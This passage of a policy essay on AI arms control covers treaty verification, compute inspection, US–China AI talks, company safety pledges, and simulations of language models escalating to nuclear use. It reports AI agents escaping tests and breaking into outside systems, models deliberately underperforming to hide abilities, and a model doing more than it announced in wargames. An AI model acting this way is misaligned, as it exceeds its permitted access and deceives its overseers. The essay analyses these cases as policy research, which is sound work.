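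The **Biological Weapons Convention** had neither advantage. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a starter culture fits in a small vial. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union could not check this, so the promise did little to reassure it. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues thought the Americans were lying. The Soviet programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Many people suspected a cover-up, but Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

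The INF Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, began as an offer that critics suspected was meant to be refused. In 1981 Ronald Reagan proposed that neither side have any such missiles, at a time when the Soviet Union had hundreds and the United States had not yet deployed its own. The talks collapsed in 1983, but Gorbachev later accepted much the same idea, along with inspectors who lived beside a Soviet missile factory. A new Soviet government could still accept Reagan's proposal even if it was partly propaganda.

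A complete ban made inspection easier because any banned missile was a violation, so nobody had to count them. But the right to inspect expired in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made its own accusations about American missile launchers in Europe. In 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container and launcher, but this didn't establish how far the missile could fly. The United States withdrew that August, and also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles.

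These cases suggest that agreements last longer when rivals can see violations early, but four cases can't prove it. Governments may accept inspection mainly when they already intend to comply, so some of the INF Treaty's success may be due to Gorbachev's aims. Verification also couldn't stop Japan's or Russia's aims from changing. But the two treaties that rivals could check ended openly, while the Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention without leaving it.

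### What inspectors could check in AI

Like battleships, large data centres take a long time to build, and their cooling equipment and power lines are visible in satellite images. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as a small city. A rival can therefore estimate a large site's capacity without permission, though a state might still hide one underground or inside another industrial complex.

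New chips are easier to trace than smuggled ones or those already in use. With permission, inspectors could count the chips at a site and check their serial numbers.

The number of chips also limits how much training a site can do. At full speed, 100,000 H100s could do about $10^{20}$ operations a second. At a realistic 40% of that speed, they would take about a month to complete a training run of $10^{26}$ operations. The same run would take nearly eight years on 1,000 chips, so an inspector who knew that a site had only that many could be confident that nobody had completed such a run there in a year.

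Finding out what the chips were doing is harder, because the same chips can train a new model or answer users' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model being trained. The developer would log the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to check that the log matched the records. This could work without publishing the model, but both countries would have to trust the chips and the software on them. No government is publicly known to have let a rival check its training runs this way.

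Other parts of AI development, like bacterial cultures, are hard to inspect. A finished model is a file that someone can copy onto a few drives, so inspectors can't confirm that a country has deleted every copy. They also can't see a better training method in a researcher's head. Modest further training of an existing model may need too few chips to attract attention, and developers can spread a larger run across many small sites. Tests of a finished model can miss some of its abilities, because its developer may have trained it to hide them or the model may deliberately underperform.

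Inspectors could therefore check a treaty limiting large training runs reasonably well if countries admitted them, but one banning dangerous research would be much harder to check. Limits on large runs might also push competition towards better methods and smaller runs, much as the naval treaty pushed it towards cruisers. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits as training methods improved.

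### Trading technology for restraint

A country that is behind in AI may want something in return for holding back. In their preliminary paper *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest that the leading country could share some of its discoveries if the country behind gave up the most dangerous kind of research. They compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear energy, much of it from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

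Paying the trailing country to stop racing is simpler but may not work. If it receives all the money at once, it can then resume racing. If it receives yearly payments, the leader can stop paying once the trailing country has fallen too far behind to compete. The trailing country can foresee this, so it refuses the deal.

Sharing technology can solve the problem by keeping the lagging country close enough to threaten to resume racing. Suppose the leader starts two steps ahead and advances one step a year, and the lagging country can make that threat only while the gap is three steps or less. If the lagging country accepts money and stops its research, the gap grows to four steps after two years and it can no longer make the threat. If the leader instead shares one step of progress a year, the gap stays at two steps. The lagging country can then still threaten to race, which gives the leader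 a reason to keep its promise.

Stafford and Trager find that whether countries can agree to limit an AI race depends on how far the leader is ahead. If early AI advances bring small benefits, a country that is far enough behind may agree to stay out of the race. If early advances are valuable and the prize for being first is also large, the leader will make a deal only when its rival is close enough to be a threat. In some cases, the gap must be neither too large nor too small. Developers already earn a lot from AI models, so it seems more realistic to assume that early advances are valuable.

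This conflicts with Anthropic's plan for a lead of 12 to 24 months, because a lead that large could leave China unable to punish a broken American promise. If Chinese leaders expected this, they would have less reason to accept the deal.

In extensions of their model, Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can hold even when neither country can monitor the other perfectly. Sharing also saves the two countries from duplicating each other's work, and lets the country behind avoid the leader's mistakes. The leader might hide some discoveries, but this would be harder if it wanted to sell products based on them. The two could agree that the leader will share all its research up to a certain date, or particular discoveries on a schedule.

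The NPT is an encouraging but imperfect precedent. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though Stafford and Trager acknowledge that American security guarantees and other alliances also help explain this. Critics argue that civilian nuclear assistance has sometimes helped weapons spread.

Separating safe from dangerous technology may be even harder in AI, where a better way to train a medical model could also improve a military one. The most promising things to share may be finished services, such as access to a drug research model that runs on the leader's own computers. These would be safer to share because the leader could switch them off at any time, and using them would teach the other country much less about how to rejoin the race. For the same reasons, they would do less to hold the leader to its promise.

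## Can rivals in AI agree on restraint?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for dangerous incidents. Over the same period, leading American AI companies promised to admit outside evaluators and signed an accord with the White House. None of these agreements limits how fast anyone may train a more capable model. Some might make such a limit easier to agree on, depending on what the parties promised, who can check that they comply, and what consequences they would face for a breach.

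### Two attempts at a US–China dialogue

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that an official of the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change, while the Americans saw them as a specialised channel for managing security risks.

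That November, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting. The promise was fairly easy to make, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, and neither can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check. But it covers one well-defined decision, so both sides at least know what would break it.

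The Geneva channel ended when the American administration changed, mainly because of how it was staffed, according to Asia Society. Trump and Xi started again in Beijing in May 2026. The White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that they would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days later, China's foreign ministry said they had also agreed to talks between the two governments about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

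Relations were not especially friendly at the time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists new American sanctions on Chinese companies and a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. In *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), analysts at CSIS, an American think tank, suspected that Beijing wanted stability mainly to extend the trade truce and gain time.

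Preparations for the AI talks were slow. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that the governments had not settled the date, place, agenda or delegations, and that China wanted technical rather than political talks. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reported that officials had some informal contact at G20 meetings, where both countries signed principles on emerging technologies. The formal exchange took place during trade consultations in September, about four months after the Beijing summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

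### What the two sides announced in September

Xi visited Washington a few days later. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the governments announced a dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

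ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing the arrangement in almost the same words. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the leaders had agreed to use that term, while the Chinese text kept "AI". The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese government "in" November. These differences are trivial, and the close match elsewhere suggests that officials had agreed on the wording beforehand.

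China and the United States agree less on where their talks should lead. A Chinese spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wanted the United Nations to play the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Trump administration does not share that aim, and had already rejected global governance of AI before the Geneva meeting of the UN Global Dialogue.

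It isn't entirely clear how many rounds of the dialogue have taken place. In *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the Taiwanese newspaper UDN counts the September talks, led by Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng, as the first round and gives 27 November as the date of the next. Yeni Şafak describes the November talks as the first. No public account of a meeting on 27 November seems to have appeared by early December.

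UDN also reports that officials were preparing the dialogue within the framework for trade talks. This probably gives the dialogue more weight, because senior economic officials can get a president's attention more easily than the diplomats who met in 2024. But it also makes the dialogue vulnerable to disputes over tariffs.

### What an incident channel would need

The channel addresses the danger that one government could mistake an AI accident for a deliberate attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and not know whether anyone had ordered it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche as saying it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not deliberate.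 The scenario is plausible because OpenAI's agents had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government data portal.

A telephone line would be easier to set up than the reporting rules it depends on. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. In the example, Washington can't explain the intrusion to Beijing unless the company has reported it. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer at each end. Neither government appears to have published answers.

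The two countries' earlier experience with crisis lines isn't very encouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel works in a crisis only if leaders on both sides are willing to use it. Having technical staff exchange routine reports every month might make a refusal less likely, because answering would be a habit and not look like a concession.

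### New chip limits and a friendly summit

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on AI chips. An interim rule increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Remote access had been an important gap in the controls because Chinese companies could rent chips in data centres abroad that they could not import. China could still buy Nvidia's less advanced H200 chip under licence, but Bessent said China was ordering few.

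Mint reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so the American official in charge of the AI dialogue also heads a department that drafted the latest restrictions. The two roles can be compatible if, as Amodei and others think, export controls strengthen the United States' position in negotiations. But a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether any concession on AI safety would lead to fewer restrictions.

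China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi welcomed Trump warmly, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes. Trump told Xi their countries would get along while the two of them were in power. That is a weak basis for a lasting agreement, since Trump has two years left in office and the Geneva channel ended with the last change of president. China's account of the meeting included more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", but no limits on chips or training.

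### What did Trump and Xi agree about military AI?

The best-known promise from Shenzhen comes from an interview Bessent gave to the American channel CNBC the day after the meeting. He said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Later in the interview he described an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

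These are different rules. Suppose a commander approves an operation and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets. This would satisfy Bessent's last version, because a human was involved in launching the operation, but it would break a rule that covers every military decision. The broad version is also hard to believe if taken literally. Both navies have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor might be too slow to approve each shot. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) also asks whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

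The Chinese account was vaguer. The state news agency reported Xi as saying the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz says the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention any limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but Beijing could easily say later that he had only expressed a general hope.

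The 2024 promise was narrower than the new one but firmer, because both governments put it in writing. Neither promise provides for inspections. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new agreement would work. Even an inspector with full access to a drone could not easily tell how much human approval its operators would require in wartime, since a software update could change that.

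| Agreement | Promise | Who can check it | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi in Lima, 2024 | People decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Nobody outside each country's own command | No agreed penalty |
| US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | Officials meet to exchange views, with another round in or by November | Both governments, and the public if they announce their meetings | Some embarrassment |
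| AI incident channel, September 2026 | The governments set up a way to communicate about incidents | Each government, if it discovers an incident that the other did not report | Less trust in the next crisis |
| Military AI in Shenzhen, November 2026, as Bessent describes it | A human is involved at least in major military actions | Nobody at present | No agreed penalty |

The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Doral, Florida, on 14 and 15 December, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. They still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which expires on 10 January, so they may have little time for AI.

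### Why companies race when they would rather slow down

AI companies face a similar problem, but a government could enforce an agreement between those in the same country. Suppose four companies each choose whether to slow down. A company that slows down loses 5 in business and reduces a shared danger by an amount worth 3 to each of the four.

| Companies that slow down | Result for each that slows | Result for each that races |
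|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | −2 | 3 |
| Two | 1 | 6 |
| Three | 4 | 9 |
| All four | 7 | – |

All four companies would be better off slowing down together, since each would get 7 instead of 0. But whatever the others do, a company gains 2 by racing, because it saves 5 and loses only 3 in safety. Its executives could sincerely call for a joint slowdown and still race until they got one.

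A penalty of more than 2 for racing would change their choice if violations were sure to be caught. If inspectors caught only half of them, the penalty would have to be more than 4. A promise with no penalty doesn't change the incentives, although executives might still keep it out of conscience or concern for their reputation.

The example also helps explain why companies sometimes pause alone. If stopping protects a company from its own accidents, it may gain more than 5 from stopping, in which case it will stop whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's pause in September followed incidents in which its agents got past their restrictions. Another escape could have harmed OpenAI more than it harmed any competitor. Such a pause shows that a company can stop when it is frightened by its own systems, but it is little evidence of whether the company would stop to reduce a danger that everyone shares.

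In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier AI capabilities grow each year. A new international organisation would inspect the largest projects, and companies could voluntarily adopt some of its likely requirements in the meantime. The three thought that stopping superintelligence entirely would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail. More than three years later, companies have adopted some safety tests of their own, but they have not agreed to limit the rate of progress.

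Antitrust law may be part of the difficulty. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a pact to delay new models could look like such an agreement. A law that imposed the delay, like the waiting period Amodei wants, would avoid this problem and also bind companies that didn't want to join a pact.

### Pledges that companies can rewrite

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more dangerous models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Under its new safety policy, it would not pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The reasoning fits the example above, since a company that stops alone may lose its place in the market without making the world much safer.

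But the original pledge was meant for exactly those situations in which stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic could remove the pledge because it was the company's own policy, and the main consequence was public criticism. Outsiders should therefore give limited weight to any safety promise that a company can revise by itself, including the new one. Anthropic later chose to delay its next model, but that was also its own decision, and it can end the delay whenever it likes.

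By the middle of the year, the company was saying that it would slow down if every rival did too. If several companies make that offer but each waits for the others to slow first, none will start, even though their offers are compatible. They could solve this by signing a contract that takes effect for all of them when the last one signs. *Pacing the Frontier*, written by employees in July, was right that companies are under pressure not to slow down alone. But a simultaneous start would remove only part of that pressure, because each company could still gain by cheating afterwards.

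In September Amodei proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, coordinate with each other on the pace of progress, and support cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), from the news agency ANI, reports that Altman said OpenAI would match this and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Musk's remark endorsed the proposal but did not commit xAI to it. A few days later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

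Two companies have promised to admit evaluators, but no group of companies has agreed on a pace. The evaluators could still be useful for a later agreement. For instance, an evaluator inside Anthropic could confirm when the company had planned to start training its next model and when it actually started. The blog Tech Trenches complained that nobody outside the company could know this. This check would only work if the evaluators were free to publish what they found and the company could not dismiss them for it. Landemore and Tang's objection would also remain, because a foreign government has little reason to trust people whom an American laboratory invited in.

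### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board to monitor AI risks. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

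The accord covers more of the industry than any earlier pledge, and includes a company whose chief executive doubts that a slowdown is needed. Perhaps that was possible because the accord doesn't require a slowdown. A company could keep every promise while training new models as fast as it could. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own rules, but if the rules are lax or the company can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February, compliance won't mean much.

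| Commitment | Promise | Who can check it | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Mostly Anthropic itself | Criticism, and the company could change the pledge |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026 | Let independent evaluators work inside the company | The evaluators, as far as the company gives them access | Public complaints or resignations by the evaluators |
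| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | The auditor and an official chosen by Trump | No legal penalty, but perhaps the president's displeasure |
| Amodei's waiting period, not yet law | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next | Government regulators | Whatever penalty Congress sets |

The president's displeasure can harm a company even when no law requires it to do what he wants. Anthropic had learned this earlier in the year, when it was the one insisting on limits and the government objected to them.

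### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the US defence department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use restricted what the armed forces could do with Claude. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days, so that suppliers would give up their own usage restrictions.

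Anthropic accepted most military uses of Claude, but it would not let the Department of War use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei explained both exceptions in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because current models weren't reliable enough, but he accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary and had offered to help make them more reliable.

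The department said that it had no intention of doing either thing, and that existing laws and policies already dealt with them. If that was true, the two exceptions would have restricted it very little, so a deal should have been easy to reach. The disagreement was about who would decide in future. Anthropic could not be sure that the laws and policies would stay the same, or that officials would interpret them as it did. The department did not want to depend on a supplier that might refuse a request in the middle of a war. Each side worried about what the other would do later, and courteous discussion of their present intentions could not solve this commitment problem.

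Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the evening of the 27th. He threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for companies that might let an enemy sabotage American systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to cooperate. Amodei said the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The department sent new contract language the day before the deadline, but Anthropic thought the legal qualifications in it would let officials ignore the safeguards at will. Amodei replied that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

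About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some of them up to six months. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation after the deadline passed. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons. After criticism, it added clearer language about surveillance a few days later. OpenAI may have obtained much of what Anthropic wanted by tying the limits to existing law instead of its own judgement, though such limits can weaken if the law changes.

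Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, suspended the main measures and found that the government had probably punished the company illegally for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law, which left Anthropic able to work with other agencies but not on new contracts with the defence department. The dispute also helped lift Claude to the top of Apple's American download chart. In September Anthropic signed the White House Accord with the same president.

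This dispute makes it harder to trust the promise from Shenzhen. In February the defence department refused to let a company write a ban on fully autonomous weapons into a contract, though it said it did not plan to use Claude for such weapons. In November Bessent said the United States had agreed with China that humans must be involved in major military decisions. The positions are compatible, because a government may accept a limit from a rival that it would not accept from a supplier. But if the Pentagon would not give up its freedom of action in an enforceable contract at home, it will probably resist an enforceable version of the agreement with China.

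### First steps or cover for the race?

On a hopeful reading, rivals have to start with small, easy agreements. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a permanent dialogue modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss how to avoid accidents between their ships and aircraft. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends putting off red lines and limits on releases until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. In the meantime, they could share methods for handling a few narrowly defined technical risks.

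The maritime talks support this reading to some extent. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how both sides had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. The talks went ahead despite the dispute over chips, in the same week as the new chip rule. But China cancelled the same talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), from The Korea Times, reports that progress is also slow on a separate military agreement to prevent accidents, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

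Others think the talks will leave the race as it is. Researchers at the British think tank Chatham House argue that the United States has no reason to restrict its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models. They conclude that enforceable agreements are politically impossible for both countries at present, and that serious governance may come only after a crisis. Bessent's remarks fit this view. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, he called American laboratories' lead "our shield" against foreign AI and said there was "no turning back", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026).

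The evidence so far favours the sceptics on the pace of AI, since neither government has offered to train models more slowly and both are trying to build or secure more chips. Chatham House may be too pessimistic about inspections, though, because inspectors can count chips and check some training records without copying a model. The sceptics' argument is also weaker against the incident channel, because two countries that intend to keep racing still have a strong interest in not mistaking an accident for an attack. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship allows, but that dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks.

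How the governments use the channel could be better evidence of their intentions than another summit. An insincere government would probably agree to test calls and polite meetings, but it would be much less willing to report an embarrassing accident that the other side had not noticed. If Washington told Beijing that an American AI agent had entered a Chinese network, Beijing could check the report against its own records, and Washington could do the same with a similar warning from Beijing.

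## Do AI negotiators and advisers calm crises or escalate them?

Bessent said after Shenzhen that humans would stay involved in military decisions, but he didn't say who or what would advise them. Suppose a president has 20 minutes to decide whether an intrusion into an American network is an accident or an attack, and an AI system drafts his options. If the draft omits a call to Beijing, he may not think of using the incident channel. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that language models may still shape the assessments and options those humans receive. Jacobs reports in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that Tong Zhao of Princeton thinks planners will be most tempted to rely on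 AI when they have very little time.

AI advisers could ruin talks between two governments that both want a deal if they habitually recommend threats, or save the talks if they stay calmer than frightened officials. Researchers have studied these habits mainly through simulations in which language models run fictional countries.

### Language models as national leaders

The best-known early experiment is Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, copies of one language model ran several invented countries. The researchers tested five models, and all five escalated. Some of the countries fell into arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The escalation was often sudden and followed no predictable pattern.

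Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in more detail in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move and announced what it would do. It then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement, and neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved.

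In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in limited strikes on military targets. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Full strategic nuclear war broke out three times, though only Gemini chose it deliberately. Eight of the 30 actions involved some concession, and no model picked any of them. The mildest action any model took, returning its forces to their starting positions, made up about 7% of all choices.

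| Model | Games in which it used nuclear weapons | Actions that matched its announcement | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 72% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 50% | 25% | 38% |

Claude's honesty varied with the severity of its actions, which the averages don't show. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when they were mild, but once it moved towards nuclear weapons, it usually did more than it had announced. Its opponents could see this in the record of recent turns and still failed to adjust. This is a warning for governments that hope to build trust through small early promises, because a party that keeps its word when little is at stake may not do so in a crisis.

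Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in one of six games and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in all eight games. In one game against Gemini, it repeatedly threatened more than it carried out, then chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes on the last turn, which it called "controlled". Gemini had noted GPT-5.2's record of bluffing and predicted a conventional attack.

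Payne can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios, since the games with deadlines also included the most frightening scenarios, such as an expected first strike. In those games, whoever held more territory when time ran out won everything. A negotiator who sets a deadline to expose stalling should therefore avoid one that leaves the weaker side with nothing. If a freeze on AI training simply expires, both sides can still resume negotiations.

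Nuclear threats rarely made the other side back down in Payne's games. After one side took any nuclear step, from a warning to a strike, the other reduced its level of force only 25% of the time, or 18% if the step was a strike. Two copies of Claude, which found each other's threats believable, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings.

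### Would people have done better?

Payne had no human players, so his results can't show that models are more aggressive than people. The closest comparison is a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues more cautiously write that the models' responses can be more aggressive and change with the scenario. The 2024 game had no nuclear options, and the models it tested are now old.

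No leader has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but that record is a difficult standard for any game. League and Dawson, wargame designers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, warn in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that wargames also bias human players strongly towards action. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear crises with human players, think games between models reveal little about how human leaders would behave. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), they suggest that models escalate partly because of their training data. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Records of the private meetings in which officials doubt those threats rarely reach the training data.

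Simulated leaders also lose nothing if a city is destroyed. This is a good reason not to treat them as stand-ins for presidents, but it is a weaker objection to using the results to judge AI advisers, because an AI adviser would have nothing to lose in a real crisis either.

### How much depends on the game

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that acted more forcefully took territory from the other in proportion to the gap between their actions. This left almost no bargaining range, since a model that made a concession while its rival pressed on would have lost territory. The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the models were told that appearing weak would cause allies to defect, and in another that whoever struck first would probably survive.

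Payne also added random accidents, which could only make an action more extreme. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. Jacobs presents this figure as evidence that the models misjudged their own actions, but the accidents were part of the simulation. They also caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars, by raising GPT-5.2's choices to the top of the scale. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises Payne's design on this point. Accidents in real crises can also delay an attack or make it fail.

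League and Dawson got very different results with different rules. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The players avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't know whether setting their own aims or describing moves freely mattered more to the players' behavior. They want someone to vary the two separately, with the same model and scenario, in a few hundred runs.

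If they are right about aims, a government could make its AI adviser much more dangerous by how it phrases a question. The adviser might suggest nuclear threats if asked "How do we win this dispute?" but not if asked "What could both sides accept?"

Jensen and colleagues tested single decisions instead of whole crises. They wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models each version of every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but chose nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the contrast with Payne's results.

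Some of the contrast comes from the number of decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions in each. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it, which is only half the rate Payne found. The rules and instructions, or the way each side reacted to the other, probably account for much of the rest.

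The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes took those into account.

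Jensen and colleagues' questions about arms control matter most for negotiation. Two models, GLM and Gemini, refused to cooperate with a proposed agreement about 70% of the time. Claude was among the less forceful models in a crisis, but it refused more often than five of the other seven. So an adviser that avoids war won't necessarily help to make treaties. However, the models could answer only yes or no. When the researchers repeated three of these questions with "none of the above" as an option, the eight models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Diplomats also set conditions, so the original refusals may exaggerate the models' hostility.

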